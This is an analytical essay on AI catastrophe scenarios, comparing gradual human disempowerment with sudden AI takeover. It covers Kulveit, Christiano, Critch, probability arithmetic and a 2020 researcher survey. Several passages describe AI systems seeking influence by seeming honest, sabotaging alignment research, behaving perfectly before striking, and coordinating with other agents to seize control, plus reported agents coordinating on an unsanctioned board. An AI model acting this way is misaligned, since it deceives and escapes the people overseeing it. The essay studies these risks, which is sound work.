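The numbers are made up. In both future columns, people's income rises while their share of the economy falls from 60% to 10%. The two columns differ in the price of necessities. If AI companies can earn more from land and electricity than farmers and households can, they will bid up the price. People might then have unlimited entertainment and excellent medicine but be unable to pay for food.

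Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the milder case with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. They illustrate the worse case with cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the system they live in.

People could reasonably disagree about whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues say it would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the future it wanted. Someone who mostly cares that people live well might accept it, as long as it stayed relative. But people who are relatively disempowered have no way to stop their disempowerment from becoming absolute, so even someone who cares only about living standards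 has good reason to worry.

### Why the careful ones lose

This assumes that people keep handing work and decisions over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to, because those who hold back will lose to competitors, like the coffee roaster that still paid people to choose its suppliers. The law may add to the pressure, since employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for human workers but have few such duties for AI systems. Countries face similar pressure from rivals, especially in military matters. Individuals who avoid AI may find it harder to take part in culture, much as it is hard to go to court without a lawyer.

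Suppose two companies of equal size make the same product. One requires a person to approve each major decision and grows 5% a year. The other doesn't and grows 15% a year. The careful company has 29% of the market after ten years and 14% after twenty. Human approval then covers a seventh of the industry instead of half, even though nobody at the careful company has changed their mind and the law hasn't changed. This result depends on the assumed gap in growth, and the careful company would grow faster if human approval prevented enough expensive mistakes.

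People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. A student who thinks AI will soon do translation has little reason to spend five years studying it, and an agency has little reason to train her. There are then fewer good translators, so customers turn to AI sooner than they otherwise would, possibly before it is ready.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

Much of this goes back to a 2019 post by Christiano, *What failure looks like*, which contains two stories that people often run together.

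In the quieter scenario, where the world goes out "with a whimper", the problem is measurement. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would be good for the country has no quick way to measure which message helped. Machine learning is extremely good at the first kind of task because it improves by trial and error. So as people rely on it more, society gets much better at reaching goals it can measure and only a little better at reaching the others.

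People will try to get around this by choosing measurable stand-ins for what they want, and these will work for a time. A police force that aims to reduce complaints will at first reduce crime, but later it may find it easier to hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. Christiano expects people to notice and patch such problems until the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning and people hand it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, especially since people really will be getting richer for some of this time.

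The other story, which ends "with a bang", is slow and involves many AI systems. Those that seek influence cooperate until a war or a cyberattack makes many automated systems fail at once. Training could produce such systems because it tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well gets people to use it. Selecting for systems that seem honest doesn't remove the problem, because seeming honest is then the best way to gain influence. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which a general gives an order and nothing happens.

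Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

The measurement story adds to the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues by explaining how an institution can drift while its official purpose and its statistics both look fine. But Christiano presented both stories as what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose control even if every system follows its instructions. The influence-seeking story describes a takeover, so evidence of scheming AI systems should not count as evidence for gradual disempowerment, nor should an absence of scheming be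 a reason to dismiss that risk.

### Critch's process without a culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch asks what all such stories have in common, whichever companies or machines are involved. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result even if someone disturbs it, and it matters little who takes which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and she catches up. Different people lead at different times. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend not to go.

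Critch's main example is the "production web". Companies buy software that does the work of managers, replace most of their staff, and then trade mainly with other automated companies because these respond faster. They stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Goods are very cheap, so nobody can show the harm to consumers that a competition case depends on. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on these companies for their basic needs.

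Critch then changes the details of the story. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In a third, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax these rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. All the versions end the same way, which he attributes to competitive pressure. If one route to faster production closes, companies that find another one grow instead.

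Critch wrote all of the versions, so their similar endings illustrate his idea but aren't evidence for it. His contribution to the argument is mostly practical. If the process is robust, making one company's AI system safe or shutting it down changes little except who takes part. He therefore wants work on reducing the pressure itself and helping competitors cooperate, as well as work on individual systems. He also notes that some robust processes are good for people. Hospitals and airlines, for example, have procedures that keep patients and passengers safe as staff come and go.

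### Would loyal AI systems let it happen?

Critics often argue that loyal AI systems would warn people about this kind of harm. An automated company head that truly served its shareholders would tell them that the company was about to make their lives worse. If everyone had a wise and honest AI adviser, millions of people would hear the same warning and could act on it. A production web that poisons its own owners' drinking water looks much more like a set of disloyal systems than a failure of cooperation among loyal ones.

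A company's board might at first meet its AI chief executive every week. The meetings slow the company down, so the board makes them monthly and later lets the system act without asking. The system warns that its decisions will match the members' wishes less closely, but they tell it to carry on because their competitors have done the same. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down together, but none can do so alone, and competition law may forbid them to agree on it. The board loses some control because the companies have no such agreement, even though its AI system has been loyal throughout.

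The main crux is whether loyal AI systems could produce that agreement. They might be much better than people at finding deals and checking that others keep them. They might also be much better at bluffing and making threats, and a weaker party might refuse a complicated deal that it couldn't understand. Nobody knows whether agreements become easier or harder to reach when everyone gets smarter at the same time. The advisers may also be unequal, as when a citizen with one AI system negotiates with a government that runs tens of thousands.

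In the long run, supporting people will probably cost very little in a vast automated economy, so competition needn't squeeze them out. The danger comes earlier, when a company that skips human approval might grow much faster than one that requires it, as in the example of the two companies.

### Is handing over control bad, and could people take it back?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to the assumption that it is bad to hand decisions to AI. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so keeping them in charge of everything could be a serious mistake. An aligned system could handle many problems better and might even increase people's effective control. The paper also questions why society couldn't deal with the problems as they come up. It offers a guess that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or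 a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Handing over decisions can increase control over the result, as it does for someone who hires a lawyer, but that client can also dismiss the lawyer. The comparison is hard to apply to the world Christiano describes in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), which has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People there can't return to the old arrangement because there is no other workforce. The AI workforce could also stop them if they tried, and almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would be against going back.

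Dealing with problems as they arise works only if people notice them while they can still reverse course. Mass unemployment would be hard to miss, and people would demand action early. A government that gradually cares less about its citizens' opinions is harder to spot, because elections still take place and public services may even improve. The objection is therefore much stronger for the economy than for the state.

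### Would owners and voters stay in charge?

People may lose control even if they own the companies, at least on paper, and live on profits instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Christiano raises a different worry in his measurement story, that investors could own shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into believing that their money affects the world.

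The aristocracy example is less decisive than it looks. A duke's wealth was mostly in land, whereas a modern saver can own a small piece of every large company, including the ones that overtake the others. Many aristocratic families also stayed rich for generations after losing political power, which fits relative rather than absolute disempowerment. However, shares are worth something only while a government enforces the owner's rights, so we still need a reason to expect governments to keep doing so. Share ownership also does nothing for people who have no shares.

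Voters have a simpler defence, since they can elect a government that taxes AI companies and limits what they do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. They expect these measures to be stopgaps, because whenever a rule forbids a valuable use of AI, someone has a reason to get around it. A country that adopts them alone could fall behind, and the strongest economies might then be those whose people had the least control. Two or three large economies acting together would be in a much better position, which is a reason to negotiate treaties.

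### Why would nobody fight back?

According to Jedlička, the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of control makes the next one more likely. Real societies also have feedback that works the other way, because people who lose out from a technology organise against it. Their reaction can slow the technology, change its direction or start a war.

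Jedlička's historical cases are the Luddites, who broke machines in the English textile industry in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He sees early versions of this resistance today in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data, and a screenwriters' strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites. He imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and radicals who want to stop it.

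He also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social security, China's ruling party can control both deployment and public discussion of it, and the United States relies much more on voluntary measures. He suggests there could be a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that happens because people expect superhuman AI, possibly before it exists. Fear of a machine takeover might cause a ban, a revolution or a crackdown that changes how AI develops.

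This is a serious gap in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who mention revolution mainly to explain how AI-equipped police could prevent it. It is less of a gap in the older stories. Christiano expects populist movements for reform, but he thinks most will be poorly aimed and that countries that do slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. In Critch's story, an attempt to shut down the production web fails because it would require a civil war. Jedlička might answer that both assume opposition loses.

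Jedlička's own examples don't settle the matter. He acknowledges that the Luddites and the Swing rioters had little lasting effect. Later workers did win shorter hours, safer factories and the vote, but much of their strength came from employers needing them to run the factories, and AI might remove that implicit control. Resistance therefore seems most likely to work early, while companies and armies still need people. The precedents are much less encouraging if it comes only after most of the work has gone. Jedlička doesn't say whether early or late resistance is more likely. He accepts that the future might follow the gradual story for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that his framework isn't a complete predictive model.

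### What could anyone measure?

The thesis describes a slow process, so signs of it should appear before humans lose control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking many measures, including labour's share of income, AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how much popular content people still create, and the complexity of laws. They do not report results for these measures or say which levels would count as a point of no return.

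The most familiar indicator is labour's share of income. In the United States it stayed at around 60% for a century, which is evidence that earlier waves of automation didn't push workers out of the economy as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that might do nearly every task. A fall in the share wouldn't prove the thesis, because it could have other causes, such as a few very profitable companies gaining market share. Standard figures also combine income from AI systems with income from buildings and machines, which is why Kulveit and colleagues want a separate figure for AI.

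Wages could mislead people even more. In a simple model presented by Kulveit and colleagues, based on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, AI takes over a growing share of tasks until it does them all. Wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks and AI makes them more productive. They then collapse before automation is complete, so years of rising wages would give workers almost no indication of what comes next.

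Counting the companies that use AI doesn't show how many have handed decisions to it. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu and a bank that lets an AI system approve loans both count as adopters, but only the bank has given up a decision. Employment among young people in jobs that AI can do is more informative, because employers who expect automation would probably stop training beginners before they dismissed experienced staff. A growing employment gap between these young workers and their peers would fit the prediction about skills, but it could also come from a downturn in the industries that hire them or the end of an earlier hiring boom. And if the young people found equally good work elsewhere, they wouldn't have lost any influence.

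Some small signs of this erosion have appeared in culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became moody and manipulative and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. The harm was minor, and people did most of the spreading. Jedlička cites a controlled study from 2026 in which children became attached to home robots within days and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. The study shows that people can form strong bonds with machines, but not that these bonds replace human ones or change who has power.

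The central predictions remain untested. Nobody has observed a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, so the claim that it would neglect its citizens rests on a comparison with oil states. It is also unknown whether companies without human oversight beat careful ones over many years and across whole industries, or whether the careful ones survive because they make fewer disastrous mistakes. Nor has anyone seen a large economy in which people lose control even though every AI system is loyal. The claim that this could happen most clearly separates Kulveit and colleagues from Christiano. The claim that the loss would be irreversible may be impossible to test safely, since the only direct test is to lose control and try to regain it.

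## Can both happen, and what does probability require of someone who fears both?

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a sudden takeover at 60% and the chance of gradual disempowerment at 60%. These estimates add up to 120%, so they are inconsistent if the events can't both happen and each number is the ordinary probability that the event occurs. The forecaster might deny either condition, and there are decent arguments for denying both.

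### The case for rivalry

Both risks end with people out of power, but they seem to need different conditions. A sudden unipolar takeover needs a large lead, while gradual disempowerment needs close competition. A company with a secure two-year lead could have a person approve every major decision without being overtaken. So news that the leading laboratories are within weeks of one another should make a forecaster less worried about a single system seizing control and more worried about gradual disempowerment.

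The stories also seem to need different kinds of progress. The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without a sharp jump in what AI can do, but it takes time. A government needs years to move from taxing wages to taxing AI profits, and an army needs years to replace its soldiers with machines. If a system went from human level to far beyond it in six weeks and then struck, almost none of this would have happened by then. This contrast matters less than the one about leads, because takeoff time cancels out in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, so a fast takeoff may still leave several systems rather than one.

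*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger only if AI systems stay somewhat misaligned for years without ever scheming. Badly misaligned systems would seek power, so the danger would be a takeover, while very well aligned systems would warn people and help them stay in control. The middle state may not last, because for as long as disempowerment continued, people would have millions of superhuman systems working on alignment and thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans. If those systems made some progress, each generation would help align the next. If they made none, they might well be sabotaging the work, and the danger would again be a takeover.

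A reply in the same notes describes a world of about 20 leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs. People there don't much want better alignment. They prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they come to think it's fine for an AI to spend some resources on aims of its own. The minority who insist on truthful systems use AI less, start fewer AI companies and lose ground. Customers stop rewarding alignment research, though nobody sabotages it. Since people already choose products that flatter them, the middle state may be more stable than the argument about self-improving alignment suggests.

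The simplest argument that the two risks exclude each other depends on which comes first. If an AI system seizes control in 2031, people have no control left to lose gradually in 2035.

### What the numbers must satisfy

If two events exclude each other, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Gradual disempowerment could then happen only in worlds without a takeover, which gives a more useful rule:

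P(gradual) = P(gradual given no takeover) × (1 − P(takeover)).

A forecaster who thinks a sudden takeover is 60% likely can give gradual disempowerment at most a 40% probability, even if they are certain it will happen if there is no takeover. If they think it is 60% likely without a takeover, its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, and the probability that one or the other happens is 84%.

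The forecaster may have meant this. Mowshowitz describes the risk in this conditional way, saying that other failures could come earlier and faster, and that gradual disempowerment also threatens worlds that would have survived them. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's estimate of an "additional 50% chance" that humanity gradually gives up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. If "additional" means on top of every other AI catastrophe, the probabilities of those catastrophes and of all the good outcomes must add up to the remaining 50%.

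Events that exclude each other are negatively correlated. If each has a probability of 30%, their covariance is 0 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09, each has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the correlation is −0.09 / 0.21, or about −0.43. Learning that a takeover had happened would cut the chance of gradual disempowerment from 30% to zero, and learning that no takeover would happen would raise it from 30% to 43%. At 50% each, the correlation would be −1, because one of the two would be certain to happen.

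This correlation describes how the two events are distributed over possible futures in one person's forecast. It doesn't imply that people who give one danger a high probability should give the other a low one. A survey measures how forecasts differ between people, and some people may give both dangers higher probabilities because they expect AI to be more dangerous in general.

### Two answers from one forecaster

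Competing causes of death raise a similar problem. The chance that a patient dies of cancer before 80 can mean how often cancer kills such patients when heart disease kills some of them first, or how often it would if nobody died of heart disease. The second number is always at least as high, and it can be much higher for old or sick patients.

The same happens with the two AI dangers. Suppose each has a constant hazard of 0.05 a year over the next 20 years, where the hazard is the rate at which the event happens in worlds where neither event has happened yet. Either danger alone would have a probability of 1 − e^(−0.05 × 20) = 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. With both present, the rates add up to 0.10, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. Because the rates are equal, each event comes first in half of those cases, or 43% of all cases.

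| What the forecaster answers | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely would it be if the other danger didn't exist? | 63% | 63% | 126% |
| How likely is it to happen first? | 43% | 43% | 86% |

Most people would call all four of these probabilities high. A forecaster can give 63% for each danger without error if they estimate each one while setting the other aside. It is an error to add the two numbers and treat the sum as the chance of a catastrophe.

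The distinction also affects how much prevention can achieve. If someone found a way to stop all takeovers, the total risk would fall from 86% to 63%, a drop of 23 points, although takeovers accounted for 43. The other 20 points are cases in which people would escape a takeover and then lose control gradually.

The example assumes that both dangers are equally likely in every year, which is probably wrong. Suppose instead that takeover has a hazard of 0.10 a year for the first ten years and zero afterwards, while gradual disempowerment has a hazard of zero for the first ten years and 0.10 a year for the next ten. Each would still have a 63% chance of happening if the other were absent. But takeover comes first in 63% of futures and gradual disempowerment in only 23%. Someone who finds the two equally threatening but expects takeover to come earlier should therefore give them very different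 ordinary probabilities.

Another assumption is that worlds that escape a takeover are no safer from gradual disempowerment than the rest. They probably are safer, because whatever prevented the takeover may also help prevent disempowerment. Suppose half of all possible worlds are careless, with an 80% chance of a takeover and, failing that, an 80% chance of gradual disempowerment. In the other, careful half, both chances are 20%. If takeovers were impossible, half of all worlds would end in gradual disempowerment. But most careless worlds are taken over first, so four-fifths of the surviving worlds are careful, and the chance of gradual disempowerment among the survivors is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Since half of all worlds survive, the overall chance of gradual disempowerment is 16%. A forecaster who multiplied 50% by the chance of surviving would get 25%.

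Fear can also change the rates. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, as when customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Expecting a takeover could lead to a ban that lowers both risks. It could also lead a government to seize the leading laboratories, which would reduce competition and concentrate a great deal of power. A constant hazard can't capture these effects, so the figures above show how the numbers fit together but are of little help in judging how large they should be.

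### Futures that contain both

The exclusivity rule also depends on treating the two events as cleanly separate. Chin, whose scoring puts the sudden and gradual scenarios far apart, warns that real risks may occur together. His example is an AI race that leads an authoritarian government to use AI for a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

The most important mixture is probably erosion followed by seizure. The forum essay *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* compares this to a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The gang frightens witnesses, bribes officers and gains a reputation that keeps people quiet, rather than beating the police in open battle, and each success makes the next one easier. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat damages people's ability to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out.

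HIV similarly destroys the immune system, and the patient then dies of an infection that a healthy person would hardly notice. A society that has handed its police, banks and power stations to AI systems might likewise lose to a takeover attempt that it could have stopped ten years earlier. The essay claims that nearly every AI takeover would involve a period of weakening like this, except in the most explosive kind of takeoff, though it admits it has no tight argument for this.

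Other accounts allow the same sequence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the catastrophic route leads to extinction only if people fail to intervene effectively, while the gradual route works through accumulated dependence. That dependence might itself make an intervention fail. The event that triggers the collapse in Kasirzadeh's account could also be an attempted takeover.

Some readers of the essay on spirals thought a sudden strike more likely. They argued that people underrate dangers they have never seen, as with airport security before September 2001, but react strongly once a threat does real damage. A misaligned system would therefore do better to behave perfectly and then strike once. Another reader pointed out that European colonialism took centuries, but conquerors such as Cortés, Pizarro and Clive won their decisive victories fairly quickly, with better technology and many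 local allies.

These objections are more compatible with the essay than they look. People will trust a system that behaves perfectly with more and more work, so it can leave them to erode their own influence. The conquerors also had local allies, which suggests that a quick victory may depend on divisions that existed long before.

A forecaster should count a future with erosion in year 3 and a seizure in year 12 as one catastrophe, because people can permanently lose control only once. If they could still have recovered in year 11, the takeover was the catastrophe and the erosion helped to cause it. If they passed the point of no return in year 8, gradual disempowerment had already happened, and the system that seized power in year 12 took it from other machines or from institutions that people no longer controlled. If each risk is defined as a way in which people finally lose control,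 the two exclude each other in every possible future. But people may not know which label is right. One reader compared the threshold to a bank failure, which happens slowly and then all at once, and noted that an organisation often can't tell whether it can still do something until it tries.

If "gradual disempowerment" instead means serious erosion, whether or not people could still reverse it, both risks can occur and may be positively correlated. Suppose institutions have a 50% chance of eroding badly, and a takeover has a 10% chance in a society that has kept them healthy and a 30% chance in one that hasn't. The overall chance of a takeover is then 20%, made up of a 15% chance of takeover after erosion and a 5% chance of takeover without it. The correlation is about +0.25, compared with −0.43 for mutually exclusive events at 30% each. Two forecasters could therefore assign the same probability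 to every possible future and still disagree about whether the two risks exclude each other, because they define gradual disempowerment differently.

A forecaster can defend giving each risk a 60% probability. If these are ordinary probabilities, there must be at least a 20% chance that both happen, because 60 + 60 − 100 = 20, and the forecaster should be able to describe how that could occur. One reasonable example is that human control erodes gradually and AI then seizes power, but this counts as both only if gradual disempowerment includes erosion that people could still have reversed.

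### One ruler, or several fast systems

A dominant power could also lose control gradually. Suppose one country wins the AI race and people still run it. Its ruler has good reasons to replace officials with AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues think governments will find such systems attractive because, if they remain under control, they don't take bribes, build power bases of their own or defy authority on grounds of conscience. After twenty years, AI systems write the laws, command the police and prepare the reports the ruler relies on for information. If the ruler can no longer check the reports or dismiss the systems, people have gradually lost control.

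*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical that people at the top would let this happen. They would want to know if they were about to lose power, and they could ask truthful AI advisers. Only a few dozen people might need to agree on a remedy, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, so they could punish anyone who cheated. In the worst case, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed and collect the proceeds later. A lone ruler wouldn't need anyone else's agreement. The objection is strong if the advisers are truthful, but much weaker if they are slightly misaligned in ways a ruler can't detect.

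Even if the ruler stays in charge, nearly everyone else might have no influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* classes this as a concentration of power because some people still have control. It expects such an outcome mainly because the human owners of capital would still receive the profits when human labour earns nothing. But on this view, the gradual mechanisms may affect billions of people exactly as Kulveit and colleagues describe without affecting a small elite in the same way. A forecaster who counts it as disempowerment only if every person loses control will give a much lower probability than one who requires nearly everyone to lose it.

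A fast transition can also end with several winners, as in Critch's flash economy. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance and thinks that 60% of fast takeoffs would have a single winner. The chance of a fast takeoff with a single winner is then 30%, and the chance of a fast takeoff with several winners is 20%. In the second case, gradual disempowerment could happen quickly. People who treat "fast" and "unipolar" as the same thing assign the whole 50% to a fast takeoff with a single winner.

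However, a world with several powers may not stay that way. *Paths to singleton* points out that an agent that expects a singleton to be possible may make an extraordinary effort to become one or to stop others from doing so. Even after ten years of what looks like gradual, competitive change, an agent that had been planning ahead could suddenly seize power.

### When do many systems count as one?

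Suppose ten AI systems of similar strength, built by ten companies, cooperate and seize control over a weekend. That is a sudden takeover, even though none of the ten ever had a lead over the others. Whether it is also unipolar depends on how one counts agents, which people disagree about.

One approach is to count goals. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough that we can treat them as one. Ten thousand copies of a model that all want the same thing would then be a single agent. They would need an advantage over people but not over each other, which weakens the argument that a unipolar takeover needs a large lead. If one company's model runs most of the banks, factories and police forces, the economy may look like the competitive world of the coffee story, with thousands of separate customers and no system ahead of the rest, even if all the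 copies share a goal.

Copies of an AI system might not share goals, because small differences in training or later experience can change them. Humans are nearly identical genetically and still want very different things. Copies working for competing owners would also receive conflicting instructions, though people worry that AI systems might ignore their instructions during a takeover.

Another approach counts the systems as one agent if serious conflict between them isn't a real possibility, even if their goals differ a little. This fits ordinary speech, since we treat the United States as one actor in a treaty negotiation and as about 330 million people in an election. It also suits people who care about the number of agents mainly because they fear wars between them. But under this approach, a multipolar world could become unipolar without any system defeating the others.

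Negotiation could have the same effect. *Paths to singleton* suggests that a stronger system might persuade a weaker one to surrender by changing its own goals. If the weaker system holds 30% of their combined resources, the stronger one could rewrite itself to want to spend between 0% and 30% of those resources on what the weaker one values. The weaker system might prefer this to fighting and losing everything, and the stronger one avoids a war. Even a single dominant AI system could therefore arise gradually, through a series of such deals and without an attack.

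Large groups of AI agents have already acted together. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports a July attack on an AI company, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

For people who want to stay in control, the number of AI systems matters less than whether they can set the systems against each other. A dictator is safer if every conspirator has to worry that another will report the plot. Likewise, if an AI system that proposes a takeover must expect others to inform on it, people are in effect dealing with many agents, however similar the systems are. If every system it approaches would join or stay silent, people face one opponent, however many companies are involved. The protection informers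 give may not last, since dictators who rely on them tend to fall to a coup eventually.

The choice of rule can change a forecast a great deal even if the forecaster's view of the future stays the same. Someone might give 30% to a takeover by one system and 30% to a takeover by several cooperating systems. They could report a 30% or a 60% chance of a unipolar takeover, depending on whether they count the second case as unipolar, but the chance that AI systems take control is 60% either way. Forecasts would be easier to compare if people gave the total first and then said how they had divided it.

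### Which premises raise both risks?

Someone may rate both dangers highly because the two share a premise, the most important probably being that AI will be able to do nearly all human work. An AI that took over while it still needed human engineers and miners would depend on the people it had beaten, and gradual disempowerment can't go far while institutions still need people. Weak institutions also raise both dangers, as the HIV comparison suggests.

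It is less clear how well corrigibility, meaning that AI systems let people correct them or switch them off, protects against both risks. One commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter post argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly what corrigibility would solve, in reply to the claim that technical success is necessary but not enough because nobody knows what to do with it. Corrigible systems would make gradual disempowerment easier to reverse, but only if somebody decided to reverse it, and the first company or country to try could still lose out to competitors. Corrigibility therefore seems to protect more reliably against takeover than against gradual disempowerment.

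The entries below describe each danger taken by itself, except where one danger prevents the other by coming first.

| Premise | Sudden unipolar takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all human work | More likely: the winner doesn't need people | More likely: institutions don't need people | Raises both |
| People are slow to notice dangers or to agree on a response | More likely: an attempt meets less resistance | More likely: nobody stops the slide | Raises both |
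| Competitors cut back on safety checks | More likely: a misaligned system gets through | More likely: companies drop human approval | Raises both |
| AI systems resist correction | Much more likely | More likely, though people dispute how much | Raises both |
| One project has a long and secure lead | More likely | Less likely: it feels little competitive pressure | Trades one for the other |
| Developers sell or leak their best methods | Less likely | More likely: AI spreads and competition is close | Trades one for the other |
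| Misalignment is severe rather than mild | More likely | Less likely, mainly because a takeover comes first | Trades one for the other |
| Takeoff lasts months rather than years | Somewhat more likely, if the leader keeps its lead | Less likely: there is less time for erosion | Trades one for the other |
| AI systems hate people | No real change: a system indifferent to people could do the same | No real change: the slide needs no hostility | Touches neither |
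| A cooperating group counts as one agent | The label changes but the danger doesn't | No change | Touches neither |
| Wages rise in the early years of automation | No change | Little change: wages can rise before they collapse | Touches neither |

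## Why do some forecasters rate both risks high?

It isn't clear that many forecasters rate both risks high. Most surveys ask for a single probability that AI will end in disaster, without asking how much of it comes from a sudden takeover and how much from a gradual loss of control. The fullest attempt to divide it dates from August 2020, more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues published their argument.

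### What safety researchers expected in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe how they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and got answers from 75. They asked each person to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then to estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

- Superintelligence: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
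- Influence-seeking: several AI systems that have accidentally learned to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, as in Christiano's "bang".
- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future, as in Christiano's "whimper".
- War: people fight a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without AI.
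- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war.
- Anything else.

The superintelligence scenario is a sudden unipolar takeover. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals is the closest to gradual disempowerment, although it requires people to lose only "some" influence. Its wording also excludes cases where the superintelligence or influence-seeking scenario also occurs.

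None of the five named scenarios stood out, with median answers between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "anything else" was 20%. But individual answers differed a great deal. Almost all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Yet every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one respondent. For superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and the average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points. That is nearly half the distance under complete polarisation, which would be about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different scenario.

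Most respondents weren't confident either. On a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die), the median was 2.

These figures are each scenario's share of the risk of catastrophe, so they don't show how high respondents thought that risk was. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that discusses the unpublished full results, gives the median overall estimate as about 10%. Someone who put the risk at 10% and assigned 12.5% of it to each of two scenarios would give each scenario a 1.25% chance. Medians can't strictly be multiplied like this, but the typical respondent clearly didn't rate both risks high. A few people may have, because the overall estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

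Of the respondents, 69% had also lowered their estimate for superintelligence since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these people may now think other scenarios are more likely to happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. If the respondents were estimating shares of the total risk, their estimates could also have fallen simply because they added other risks. Suppose someone gives superintelligence an 8% chance and all other AI catastrophes 2%, so that superintelligence has 80% of the total. They then read about dangers they hadn't considered and add 10 points for those. The share of superintelligence falls to 40%, but its probability is still 8%.

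### Did people who feared one scenario fear the others?

When a reader asked whether any of the answers were strongly correlated, Clarke posted the coefficients for every pair of scenarios and concluded that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios". If the answers are shares of a fixed total, zero is the wrong benchmark for these coefficients, because a higher share for one scenario leaves less for the others. Otherwise, the weak correlations seem to suggest that respondents did not see the scenarios as making each other much more or less likely.

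If each person's six answers must add up to 100%, the total doesn't vary between people, so its variance is zero. That variance is also the sum of the six answers' variances and the 30 covariances between them, counting each pair twice. If every answer has the same variance v and the average covariance is c, then 6v + 30c = 0, so c = −v/5 and the average correlation is −0.2. This negative correlation would appear even if people had no opinion about how the scenarios relate, because giving more to one leaves less for the rest. A correlation of zero between two scenarios would then suggest that people who gave one a larger share also tended to give the other a larger part of what was left.

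The answers may not have had to add up to 100%. The published summary includes no such rule, but a newsletter summary on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes respondents as allocating probabilities across the options, which suggests a fixed total. The mean answers were 15% to 18% for each of the five named scenarios and 25% for the remainder. These add up to between 100% and 115%, which fits a fixed total only if most of the five means were close to 15%. Clarke and colleagues also asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so some respondents may not have answered for every scenario.

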